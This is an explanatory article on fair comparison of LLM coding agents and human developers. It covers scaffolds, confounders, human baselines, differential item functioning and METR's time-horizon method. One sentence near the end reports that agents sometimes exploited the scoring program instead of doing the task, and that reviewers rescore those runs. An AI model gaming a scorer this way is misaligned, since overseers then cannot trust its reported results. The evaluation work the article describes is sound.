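# Fair comparison of LLM coding agents and human developers

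## What can differ between a developer and a coding agent besides skill

A coding agent is a large language model together with software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. The model takes in text and produces text, which it learned to do from a very large body of writing and code. Given a bug report, products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can find the fault, change the code and run the tests, work that developers used to do by hand. Researchers therefore give agents and people the same programming tasks and compare their scores.

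A developer and a coding agent can score differently for reasons other than skill. The developer may have worked in an unfamiliar editor. The agent may have had ten attempts, or may have lacked a package that the program needs to run. Statisticians call a factor like this a confounder if it differs between the groups and affects the result but is not the factor being studied. Researchers need to hold confounders equal, or work out the direction and size of their effects, before they can read a score as a measure of skill.

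Predictions about programmers' jobs depend on comparisons of this sort. The chief executive of the business software company SAP thinks human software development there may soon cease, according to Human Resources Director's *All our human developers could be replaced by AI* (2026). Alexis Le Quoc, a cofounder of the monitoring company Datadog, says agents speed up the work dramatically but people remain essential for managing complexity, security and team-level work, according to Business Standard's *Coding agents won't replace software engineers* (2026). In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide software work into deciding, executing and delivering, and argue that AI compresses only execution. If they are right, an agent that equals a developer on well-defined tasks has matched the developer at only one part of the job.

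Safety rules can depend on the comparison too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet it is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five). Judging this requires comparing models with people, and a comparison that unfairly favors either side could trigger the threshold too early or too late. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places that family of models below High for AI self-improvement.

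### How a coding agent works

Without tools, a language model can only respond with text. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that supplies its tools, manages its memory and runs its loop of actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in OpenAI's agent. The scaffold first assembles a prompt (the text that the model receives), which contains general instructions, a list of tools, a description of the machine and its permissions, and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to take an action, such as listing the files in a folder. The scaffold carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call.

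The loop can be as short as 18 lines of code, as in Ark, a teaching agent presented in Valente's *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026). Ark gives the model five tools: list files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, and finish by submitting a patch, a list of line-by-line changes. The loop stops with an error after a fixed number of rounds. The model retains nothing between requests, so the scaffold has to resend the relevant record of earlier steps each time. That record grows, but every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one request. Scaffolds therefore summarize long records, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that this can lose instructions from early in a session.

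Scaffolds differ a good deal. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds, contrasts a simple loop that retries after failed tests with a tree search over many candidate patches. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a scaffold update can also change the available tools or the stopping rule while the model stays the same. An agent's score therefore always reflects the model and scaffold together.

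### How a developer works

A developer usually works in an integrated development environment, a program that combines a text editor with tools for searching, running and debugging code. A debugger lets the developer pause a running program and inspect its values line by line. *Evolving with AI* (2026) cites an earlier study of editor use in which developers spent most of their time reading, navigating and reviewing code.

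Developers also work with other people. A developer who is stuck can ask a colleague, and one who has finished usually opens a pull request, a proposed change that somebody else reviews before it joins the codebase. Developers surveyed in *Time Warp* (2025) reported meetings, debugging, design and code review, along with coding, among the main uses of their week. All ten participants in *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) reviewed code at least weekly.

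In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) distinguish copilots, which suggest code while the developer stays in command, from agents, which can carry out the same actions as a developer once they have a description of the task. In everyday use, a person can also interrupt an agent and correct it. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers score models, mostly exclude this interaction. Chen and colleagues note that the problems are well specified and nobody is there to give feedback.

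### The terms of a comparison

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. The developer or agent does the task in an environment, which includes the machine, files, installed packages, network access and computing resources. They act on that environment through an interface, such as a command line, a graphical editor or a set of tool calls. A person and an agent can share an environment but use different interfaces, for example if the person opens the project folder in an editor and the agent works on the same folder through tool calls.

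A human baseline is the measured performance of people on a task, used as the reference for a model's score. It may be a success rate or a time. For example, an agent's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to complete tasks on which the agent's predicted success rate is 50%. A baseliner is someone whom researchers pay to attempt tasks for a baseline. A maintainer is a developer who looks after a codebase and already knows it well.

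Baseliners and maintainers differ above all in context. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the evaluation group METR, defines context as information that experienced employees use but that the task description leaves out and most outside experts lack. For example, a maintainer fixing a bug may guess the cause from past bugs, find the right file quickly, and know whether the organisation would rather have a quick patch or a thorough repair. Readers therefore need to know whose performance a baseline records in order to interpret it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, calls for details that are also relevant to code: the number of human participants, their qualifications and recruitment, the resources they had, and any differences between their test and the model's.

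Scoring usually relies on automatic tests, small programs that run the code on a chosen input and check the output. The solver can read or run visible tests while working, but cannot see the hidden tests that the scorer uses. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes real bug reports and feature requests from public Python projects and scores each patch with the project's hidden test suite (Bhati, 2026, *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle*).

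### One bug, fixed twice

In an invented example, a small open-source library reads comma-separated files with one record per line. A user reports that the last record sometimes goes missing. The parser collects characters until it reaches a line break and only then adds the record to its list, so it loses the last record if the file doesn't end with a line break. Two extra lines of code would add whatever is left over at the end.

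Some files are incomplete because a download was interrupted, often in the middle of a quoted field. Two years earlier, a partial record from such a file corrupted a user's accounts, and the maintainers agreed that the parser must never return one. Their agreement is in an old discussion thread, and the bug report does not mention it.

A maintainer picks up the bug report, asks the user for a sample file and gets one. The project already runs on the maintainer's laptop. The maintainer pauses the debugger at the end of the loop, sees the leftover text, and recognizes the danger because they remember the thread. The fix adds the leftover record unless a quotation mark is still open. The project's tests pass, a colleague asks for a clearer variable name, and the change is merged. The work takes forty minutes, spread over a day.

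The agent starts with the text of the bug report and an instruction to fix the bug. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code gives a typical sequence: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit, and run the tests again. Here the agent can't run the tests, because the suite needs a package that isn't installed and the machine has no network access. The agent writes a short script to reproduce the bug, finds the loop, adds the two obvious lines, sees the missing record appear, and submits its patch after four minutes. The patch passes the hidden tests on an ordinary file and on a file without a final line break, but fails the third, on the interrupted download. A pass requires all three, so the comparison records a pass for the maintainer and a fail for the agent.

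Skill at writing parsers explains very little of that result. The maintainer could question the user, while the agent had only the written instructions. The maintainer also had a debugger and a machine on which the tests ran. The agent had a command line, but with only Ark's five tools it could not have run its script. The decisive difference was the old thread. A contractor new to the project might well have written the same two lines and also scored zero. Knowledge can also favour the agent. If the corrected parser was public when the model's developer gathered its training data, the model may have been trained on the answer. Kwa and colleagues keep most of their longer tasks private to make that less likely.

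Feedback would also have changed the outcome. If the third test had been visible and the package present, the agent would have seen its patch fail and could have tried again in the next round of the loop.

A developer and a coding agent can also work under different resource limits. Experimenters often cap an agent's run. The agent in *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), for instance, stops after a set number of turns or 30 minutes. A person's limits are looser and harder to see. They include pay, because a contractor who earns a fee per solved task has a reason to drop a difficult one. Differences in computing power matter a great deal when the task is to train a model or compile a large program, but hardly at all when it is to write a parser.

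An agent's measured success rate depends on how many attempts it gets and whether one or all of them must succeed. Suppose one run in four happens to include the check for an open quotation mark. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, called pass@k. The chance that all *k* succeed is *p*^*k*, called pass^k. With *p* at one quarter and ten attempts, the same agent has a pass@k of about 94% and a pass^k of about one in a million. The higher figure also assumes that the good patch can be picked out from the ten, which a benchmark does with hidden tests. A maintainer who submits a single patch has no hidden tests to select it, but may have run the code many times before submitting.

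It is debatable whether the third hidden test is fair. Anthropic advises that everything an evaluation's grader checks should be clear from the task description. It cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, where a test could require a script at a file path that the instructions never gave. By that standard, the parser task is faulty. But real repairs must follow rules that nobody wrote into the bug report, and a benchmark that removes all such rules measures something easier than the job. The tests also don't check the variable name that bothered the reviewer.

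### Six groups of differences

The differences in the parser case fall into six groups, and each can help either side.

| Group | What can differ | How it can favour the developer | How it can favour the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Editor, debugger, command line, tool calls | The agent's tools leave out something the task needs | The person has to give up a familiar editor for a bare terminal |
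| Environment | Machine, packages, network access, computing power | The project already runs on the developer's own machine | The agent gets a prepared machine while the person has to install everything |
| Information | Instructions, documentation, context, earlier sight of the answer | A maintainer knows the project's history and unwritten rules | The model met the project or its published fix in training |
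| Feedback | Visible tests, error messages, replies from other people | The person can question a user or a colleague | The agent can run tests that the person cannot |
| Effort | Time, attempts, pay, limits on turns | A cap stops the agent partway through | The agent gets many attempts and the person has little reason to persist |
| Scoring | Hidden tests, human review, the rule for combining attempts | Hidden tests check a convention that only insiders know | Tests overlook untidy code that a reviewer would send back |

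Differences in interface, environment, information and limits can affect one another. A contractor with a week to spare can read the old threads, so a longer time limit can also provide more information, and a visible test gives information about how the work will be scored. Identical treatment can also affect the two sides differently. If both get the same bare terminal, the person loses an editor and the agent may lose nothing. Some researchers accept this and run equal-conditions comparisons, in which both sides have the same interface, environment, information and limits. Others prefer best-conditions comparisons, in which each side works with the tools and workflow that suit it best.

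## Conceptual arguments: equal conditions, best conditions and one shared task set

Psychologists had to choose between equal conditions and best conditions long before coding agents existed. An infant or a chimpanzee may fail a test designed for adults because it lacks the ability or because the test doesn't suit it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks researchers to consider both explanations when a machine fails.

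### Performance and competence

Competence is the knowledge behind an ability, in the form of internal rules and states, while performance is what a system does when prompted to use that knowledge. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the right form. A listener who gets lost in a sentence with four nested clauses may know the grammar but have run out of working memory. Firestone calls such obstacles performance constraints. An English speaker who can't follow Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge.

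Changing the test can separate these causes. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, so psychologists tried a test that needs no motor control. They showed babies a puppet show in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they had expected those objects to fall. In contrast, removing an obvious obstacle did not close the language gap between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

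Firestone draws three rules from research on machine vision, one of which is to give machines human-like limits. A faint pattern, invisible to people, can make an image classifier call a cat a dog, and some researchers took this as proof that machines process images very differently from people. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers and searched for patterns that still fooled them. Those patterns gave the cat visibly doglike features, and people who saw the picture briefly also called it a dog.

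Another rule is to place the same limits on humans as on machines. Some classifiers confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", but they have to pick from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from such labels, the people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.

The last rule is to fit the task to each participant. Psychologists who study how rewards affect learning give water to rodents and stickers to children, because the same reward would not be equivalent for both. In vision research that used image patches from experiments on people, people's accuracy dropped sharply once a patch shrank below a critical size, while machines' accuracy declined gradually. When Funke and colleagues generated patches from an experiment on machines instead, the machines' accuracy fell just as sharply.

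For programming, the first two rules point towards equal conditions. Researchers could, for example, allow an agent only one attempt or give a developer a bare terminal. The third rule points towards best conditions, with a debugger for the developer and tool calls for the agent. Firestone doesn't expect any one study to follow all three rules, but does demand that anyone who infers a deep difference from a score gap either test the relevant constraints or explain why they don't matter.

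Some gaps between people and machines remain even when the comparison is fair. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned almost nothing from a million. The people and the networks had the same two possible answers, and the images were simple. A similarly strong case against a coding agent would require it to fail across several scaffolds, with the right packages installed and a clear task description.

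Firestone's evidence comes from image classifiers, and *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction between performance and competence to language models. It is harder to say what counts as a mere constraint for coding agents. A short context window may hide what a model knows, but it is also part of the agent the customer buys. An employer mostly cares about performance, since knowledge the agent doesn't use in its code is of little use. A safety evaluator has more reason to care about competence, because a better scaffold could later reveal an ability that the tested one hid.

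### A two-by-two example

In this hypothetical comparison, people and an agent attempt the same kinds of programming task in a bare shell (a command line without an editor or debugger) and in a graphical editor. The success rates below are invented.

| | Bare shell | Graphical editor | Each side's best interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 70% | 70% (editor) |
| Agent | 60% | 55% | 60% (shell) |
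| Lead | Agent by 10 points | People by 15 points | People by 10 points |

All three leads are correct. The two equal-conditions comparisons disagree because people score 20 points higher with the editor, while the agent scores 5 points lower. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of the interface depends on who is using it. The interaction here is 25 points, which is larger than any of the leads.

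Averaging doesn't settle the comparison, because the result depends on how each setting is weighted. If a share *w* of the work takes place in the shell and the rest in the editor, the agent's lead in points is 10*w* − 15(1 − *w*), which equals 25*w* − 15. The agent therefore leads only if *w* is above 0.6. With an even split, people lead by 2.5 points. The right value of *w* depends on where the work will be done, not on anyone's skill.

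If each of the four success rates comes from 100 independent attempts, a 10-point lead has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could easily produce it. The interaction has a standard error of about 10 points, but chance is less likely to produce it. Experiments that swap scaffolds or editors can show how large such interactions are in practice.

An equal-conditions comparison is useful when the setting is fixed. A company whose servers offer only a command line should look at the shell column. Equal conditions also help researchers look for causes of the gap, since researchers can change one condition at a time and see how the gap changes. But equal conditions don't isolate programming skill, because the shell scores partly measure how well each side copes without an editor.

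A best-conditions comparison suits decisions in which each side will be free to choose its tools, such as whether to give a job to a developer or an agent, or whether a model could replace research staff, as in Anthropic's threshold. Both sides can still receive the same description and visible tests.

The best conditions are hard to find. Researchers can try fifty scaffolds in a few days, but they can't retrain a developer on fifty editors. Picking the highest of fifty noisy scores will also overstate the agent's performance, unless the researchers choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and measure it on another. Comparisons can also be biased against the agent. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Buckner, 2019) uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. Firestone describes the typical form, in which a skilled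 person in favourable conditions is compared with a machine in unfavourable ones. Publishing only the editor column would be an example of this.

### Collecting a human baseline

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, turn Firestone's ideas into practical advice. They object that claims of superhuman performance often rest on very little human data. One such claim, about image classification, relied on a single human annotator.

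Their framework has three principles. Researchers should first consider how people and algorithms differ, for instance in memory, fatigue and experience of the world, and decide which differences to control. They should then match the trials, so that both groups face the same material at the same difficulty. Finally, they should run the human part as a psychology study, with a pilot, a random task order, fair pay and ethical review. Members of the research team should not serve as participants, because they already have views about how to do the task.

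Cowley and colleagues tested this on one-shot learning, in which the learner has to recognize a category after seeing one example. They used computer-generated nonsense objects so that no participant could draw on earlier experience, and labelled the categories with letters to avoid the influence of language. Blurred reminder images reduced the load on memory. They recruited participants through Amazon's crowdworking site, kept 134 after quality checks, and compared them with an image classifier on 200 trials.

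On the hard trials, the classifier recognized 79.6% of objects from categories with five examples, against 71.9% for people. For the category with one example, the classifier recognized 36.7% and people 70.4%. Which did better depended on the amount of training, much as it depended on the interface in the two-by-two example. Cowley and colleagues attribute the classifier's drop to its poor handling of unequal numbers of examples. They also concede that participants may have compared each new object with the blurred reminders, which would have made the task easier than intended.

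Such tight control is possible because the task is tiny. Researchers could invent a programming language that neither developers nor models had seen, but they would learn little about ordinary software work, which depends heavily on experience. The framework also aims only to remove bias for or against people, and the paper notes that bias for or against the algorithm needs separate attention.

### Giving both groups the same tasks

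Matching the trials exactly means using one task set for everybody. Neither group can then score higher because it drew easier tasks. Researchers can also compare the groups task by task. If people and an agent each solve 60 of 100 tasks, they may have solved the same 60 or have as few as 20 in common, and researchers couldn't tell which if each group had a separate task set.

A stranger must be able to do a shared task from its description alone, and a text-based agent must be able to do it without looking at a screen. These requirements exclude help from colleagues, old discussion threads, much visual judgment and learning on the job. *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that 850 SWE-bench tasks come from Django, a web framework, yet solving one has no effect on a later one. A developer who had fixed even ten Django bugs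 would know the project much better than at the start.

Filtering is harder to notice and can distort the comparison more. Suppose 50 tasks in a pool of 100 suit agents, so that an agent solves each with probability 0.9 and a person with probability 0.3. The other 50 suit people, and the probabilities are reversed. Agents and people both average 60%. To build a hard benchmark, researchers run the agent once on each task and discard every task it solves. On average, 40 tasks remain, and 35 of them suit people. On fresh attempts at the remaining tasks, the agent now averages 37.5% and people average 82.5%.

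Filtering by human success has a similar effect. If the researchers instead keep only the tasks that one person solved, about 60 remain, and people score 75% against the agent's 45%, though neither group's skill has changed. There are good reasons for both filters, since a benchmark that every model passes is useless and a task that nobody can solve may be broken. Cowley and colleagues themselves recommend screening out trials that may be too difficult or frustrating, because discouraged participants produce poor data. A safer filter would use something other than either group's results, such as whether a reference solution passes the tests. Failing that, a benchmark's creators should at least publish the filter and the size of the original pool.

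Contamination, meaning earlier exposure to a task or its answer, is also harder to screen for in models than in people, because a model's answers about what it has seen are unreliable. With human participants, Cowley and colleagues could exclude anyone who had taken part in their laboratory's earlier tasks. Keeping the tasks private reduces the risk for both groups but makes it harder for outsiders to check the tasks' quality.

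A human baseline costs $240,000 if three people attempt each of 200 four-hour tasks at $100 an hour. Repeating an agent's run is usually far cheaper. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) describes a physics test in which three chatbots each answered 21 questions 30 times, giving 1,890 responses.

People also can't repeat a task afresh, because they remember it. Thirty runs give a fair estimate of one agent's chance of solving one task, but with people, researchers can only observe what share of a group solves it. A human success rate of 50% could mean that everyone had an even chance, or that half the group was certain to succeed and the other half certain to fail. For the same reason, no developer can do the same task afresh in both interfaces of the two-by-two design, so researchers have to divide the people or the tasks between the interfaces.

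### Tasks that are harder for one group

Some tasks in a shared set may suit one group for reasons that have little to do with programming. Exam designers have a similar problem. A student who knows the mathematics but is still learning English may get a question wrong because its wording is complicated. Exam designers look for such questions by testing for differential item functioning (DIF). A question shows DIF if members of two groups with the same overall ability have different chances of answering it correctly. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial on the method, includes a simulated test on which two groups have identical distributions of total scores even though some questions are biased.

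In an invented example of the calculation, one of ten tasks describes a bug through a screenshot of a broken web page. Researchers group the developers and agent runs by their score on the other nine tasks. The group that scored six out of nine contains 40 developers and 40 agent runs.

| Score of 6 on the other nine tasks | Solved the screenshot task | Failed it | Odds of solving it |
|---|---|---|---|
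| Developers | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Agent runs | 15 | 25 | 0.6 |

The odds ratio is 3 divided by 0.6, or 5. If the task were equally hard for developers and agents of this ability, the ratio would be close to 1. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the tables from all score levels *k* into one estimate:

α = Σ(*A*ₖ*D*ₖ / *N*ₖ) ÷ Σ(*B*ₖ*C*ₖ / *N*ₖ)

Here *A* and *B* are the numbers of developers who solved and failed the task, *C* and *D* are the numbers of agent runs that solved and failed it, and *N* is the total at that level. By a common convention in testing, a ratio of at least 2 or at most 0.5 counts as a large effect.

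Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues used this method to compare people and chatbots in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. They had 931 high school students' answers to a 22-question chemistry test, and ran six chatbots on the same test 20 times each. The students averaged about 71% and the chatbots about 76%, but the differences on some questions were much larger. On one question, 55% of students and all of the chatbot responses were right. On another, 66% of students were right, compared with only 24% of the chatbot responses.

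The Mantel–Haenszel method flagged 17 of the 22 questions, and a stricter procedure based on logistic regression flagged 10. Zeinfeld and colleagues repeated the analysis 50 times with randomly chosen students in place of the chatbots to estimate the rate of false alarms. But the 120 chatbot responses came from only six models, and runs of the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the results look more certain than they are.

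On the physics test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer in 97% of runs under one wording of a question that 87% of students answer correctly. Tufino (2026) traces the chatbots' failures mostly to misread images rather than to gaps in their physics. In Firestone's terms, the failures largely reflect performance constraints.

A flagged task can still be fair. *Checking Equity* describes a question about childhood illnesses on a Czech medical school's admission test. Women did better on it than equally able men, and reviewers thought this was because women had more experience with children. The faculty kept the question because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses. By the same reasoning, the screenshot task belongs in a test of web development but perhaps not in a test of algorithm design.

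Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis compares each task with the rest of the set, so it can identify a task that is unusually hard for agents but can't show whether the whole set favors agents or humans. It also requires many people to attempt each task, and few coding benchmarks have that many.

### Alternatives to a shared set

Researchers can ask experts to estimate how long a task would take a person. An estimate takes minutes, even for a project that would last months. But it gives no success rate, and errors in the same direction don't cancel out. If experts leave out debugging and guess half the true time, an agent that can do four-hour tasks will appear to manage only two-hour ones. Timed attempts, such as those METR pays for, measure the duration directly but cost more.

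Giving humans and agents different tasks of similar difficulty follows Firestone's third rule. A maintainer could fix a bug in a familiar project while an agent fixes a comparable bug in a project that runs well in its environment. Neither has to work in an artificial setting. But it is hard to establish that two tasks are similarly difficult. The number of changed lines is a crude guide, and matching the tasks by how often each group solves them would erase the difference the study is meant to measure.

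Historical records, such as bug trackers and version histories, are easy to collect and come from real work by people with full context. They mostly show elapsed time rather than time spent working, so the maintainer's forty minutes on the parser bug would appear as a day. Abandoned attempts often leave no trace, so the records overstate how often people succeed. The recorded fixes may also be in a model's training data.

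A shared task set gives the clearest evidence when tasks are short and well specified, but for projects that last weeks, researchers may be able to collect only estimates and records. A sensible compromise is to time attempts on a random sample of tasks and use the results to correct the estimates for the rest.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge these choices only if they know about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists what an AI developer should disclose about a human baseline and gives a minimum and a fuller requirement for each topic.

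| Subject | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Their number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them, and any likely sampling bias |
| Results | Suitable summary statistics | A measure of uncertainty, reasons for the choice of statistics, and important differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources, such as internet access | How the researchers motivated participants, time spent on a typical question, and any problems that arose |
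| No human baseline | A reason for its absence and another point of comparison | Supporting details, a defence of the alternative, and its main uncertainties |

The alternative point of comparison may be a threshold that a panel of experts agrees on, or the score of a more capable model. According to the standard, comparing models only with one another can have a ratcheting effect, in which each new model looks like a small step and nobody notices how high the absolute level has become.

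AI developers don't always meet these requirements. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked reports on three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all released before the standard. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores for its chemical and biological tests, so Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. On a virology test, however, the experts had taken a harder version where they had to find every correct answer, while the model only had to pick one.

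Two results reported under the same benchmark name can come from different tasks, and that difference can alter the conclusion. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the easier version, but on the harder one o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

STREAM suggests that extending it beyond chemistry and biology, to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, would be fairly easy. A version for coding would need to add the interface on each side, how well the participants knew the codebase, which tests they could run, and how many attempts they had. STREAM grades the reporting rather than the evaluation itself, so a poor baseline can earn full credit if the report describes it completely.

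### People working with agents

All these designs set people against agents, and two position papers from 2026 object to that emphasis. Wang and colleagues argue that coding agents have become good enough for the main difficulty to lie in working with them. They cite surveys in which 84% of developers use AI coding tools and nearly half of those users don't trust the output. Their paper proposes measuring four things:

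- **Task alignment:** how closely the agent's understanding of a task matches what the user meant.
- **Steerability:** how closely the agent's behaviour after a correction matches what the user wanted.
- **Verifiability:** how often a person's judgment of the agent's output is right.
- **Adaptability:** how much the agent improves with experience.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, add that benchmarks influence what AI developers build, so comparing AI working alone with humans working alone encourages systems that replace workers. They also cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which making a model more accurate on its own could make a human–AI team less effective, because people found the model's errors harder to predict. Both papers rest mostly on argument and earlier studies. In particular, the link from benchmark design to wages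 and employment is plausible but untested.

Solo scores don't determine a team's score. If a developer can solve 70 of 100 tasks and an agent can solve 60, the number of tasks that at least one of them can solve is between 70 and 100, depending on how much their solved tasks overlap. The team benefits from the agent's additional solutions only if the developer recognizes which patches are correct. A developer who accepts bad patches on tasks they could have solved alone may end up below 70.

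However, a team's score can't replace a measure of what the agent does alone, because a strong developer may make up for a weak agent. Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns replacing staff, and a team score would not show whether a model had reached it. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and want to keep standalone tests, which they think measure something different. They give self-driving cars as a case where such tests are essential. Their plan uses cheap standalone tests for screening, simulated human partners for development, and real participants for systems close to release.

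Wang and colleagues respond to a stronger objection, that researchers should concentrate on capability and leave interaction to product designers. They answer that better collaborators won't emerge automatically, and point to ChatGPT, which became good at conversation after OpenAI built human preferences into its training. This is a good reason to measure collaboration too, but it doesn't make measuring autonomous capability less important.

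One study could do both. Kulveit and colleagues propose comparing four conditions on real issues from open-source projects: a person alone, an AI alone, a person and an AI working at the same time, and a person and an AI taking turns. They would record how many issues each condition resolves, how long this takes, and how often people are right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. They would also have to measure people's skill at working with AI, because it would be an important confounder.

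Testing developers without AI tools is becoming harder to defend as representative of normal work. If most developers now use AI tools, a developer's best workflow probably includes an agent. A best-conditions comparison would then compare a developer using an agent with an agent alone, and the difference in their results would measure what the developer still adds.

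## Timed attempts by people and agents in one environment

METR has the largest collection of timed attempts by people and agents at the same programming tasks. On most of the tasks, the people worked without AI tools and had the same instructions and environment as the agents, so the conditions were nearly equal. METR reports an agent's score as a length of human working time, called the 50% time horizon, so errors in timing the people affect the agent's score.

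### How METR times people and runs agents

Kwa and colleagues took 170 tasks from three suites. HCAST and RE-Bench already existed, and the team wrote the third, Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), because early models such as GPT-2 could do only very short tasks.

| Suite | Tasks | Length for people | Who attempted them | What METR measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Contractors | Time taken to reach a target score |
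| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Contractors | Score reached in about 8 hours |
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | METR staff | Time taken to answer one question |

An HCAST task consists of written instructions, some starting material such as code or data, and a program that scores the result. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Another, which takes just under an hour, is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a script that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster on a graphics processor. All of these tasks can be done by editing text through a command line, and most need no visual judgment.

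The timing of an HCAST task goes as follows:

1. METR gives the task to contractors with experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities.
2. Each contractor works on Vivaria, the open-source platform on which METR also runs its agents. METR records the contractor's screen and audio and reviews the recordings for cheating.
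3. The contractor tries to reach the target score. METR pays a bonus for success and another for finishing faster than other baseliners.
4. METR discards failed attempts and those with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools, and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times.
5. If no successful attempt remains, researchers estimate the time. They look at how long similar tasks took, and at trial runs that staff did under looser conditions to check that the task worked.

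RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems, instead fixes the time and measures the score. Contractors had eight hours to get the best score they could, and an agent succeeds if it reaches the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours. The contractors could use AI tools, which may have raised the score agents had to reach.

For SWAA, METR's staff answered questions such as which of four files probably contains a password. They used a purpose-built web page because the usual platform adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds.

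METR calls each human attempt a baseline. The more than 800 baselines took 2,529 hours in total. Of the 558 baselines on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded, compared with 236 of the 249 on SWAA tasks. Researchers had to estimate the time for 21 HCAST tasks.

The agents could take the same actions in the environment as the human baseliners. Most ran in a simple scaffold that let the model issue Python and Bash commands. OpenAI's o1 handled tools poorly in that scaffold, so METR gave it one that generates six possible commands at each step, scores them and runs the best. The scaffold developers worked on a separate set of tasks to avoid inflating the agents' scores.

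Each agent attempted each task about eight times in the 2025 study. METR now uses six runs, according to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates with new measurements. METR averages the results, so extra runs make the estimate more precise without giving the agent extra chances to pass. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring program instead of doing the task, and rescore them if necessary.

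METR matches the environment, instructions and scoring program fairly well for agents and people, but effort is much harder to match. An agent works until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on text or time, and METR checks that the text limit was generous enough. A human contractor can get bored, be interrupted or decide that another task pays better.

### The time horizon formula

METR turns each attempt into a success or a failure and fits a curve for each agent. The predicted probability that an agent succeeds at a task is

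*p* = σ((log *h* − log *t*) · β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) converts any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, which is why *h* is the 50% horizon. METR takes *t* from the baselines and fits *h* and β to the agent's observed successes and failures. Tasks that closely resemble one another form a family, and each task in a family of *n* gets a weight of 1/√*n* so that a large family doesn't dominate.

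Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, using base-2 logarithms. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the exponent is −2 × 0.6 = −1.2 and the agent has a 23% chance of success. On a 15-minute task, two doublings shorter than the horizon, its chance is 77%. For an 80% chance, the task must be about 12 minutes long, or 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon. This fits Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

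The formula describes an average over tasks, and an agent's results on individual tasks often differ widely from that average. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third and always failed another third. A manager who gives such an agent a two-hour task may not know in advance whether it will succeed, but running the agent again will often give the same result.

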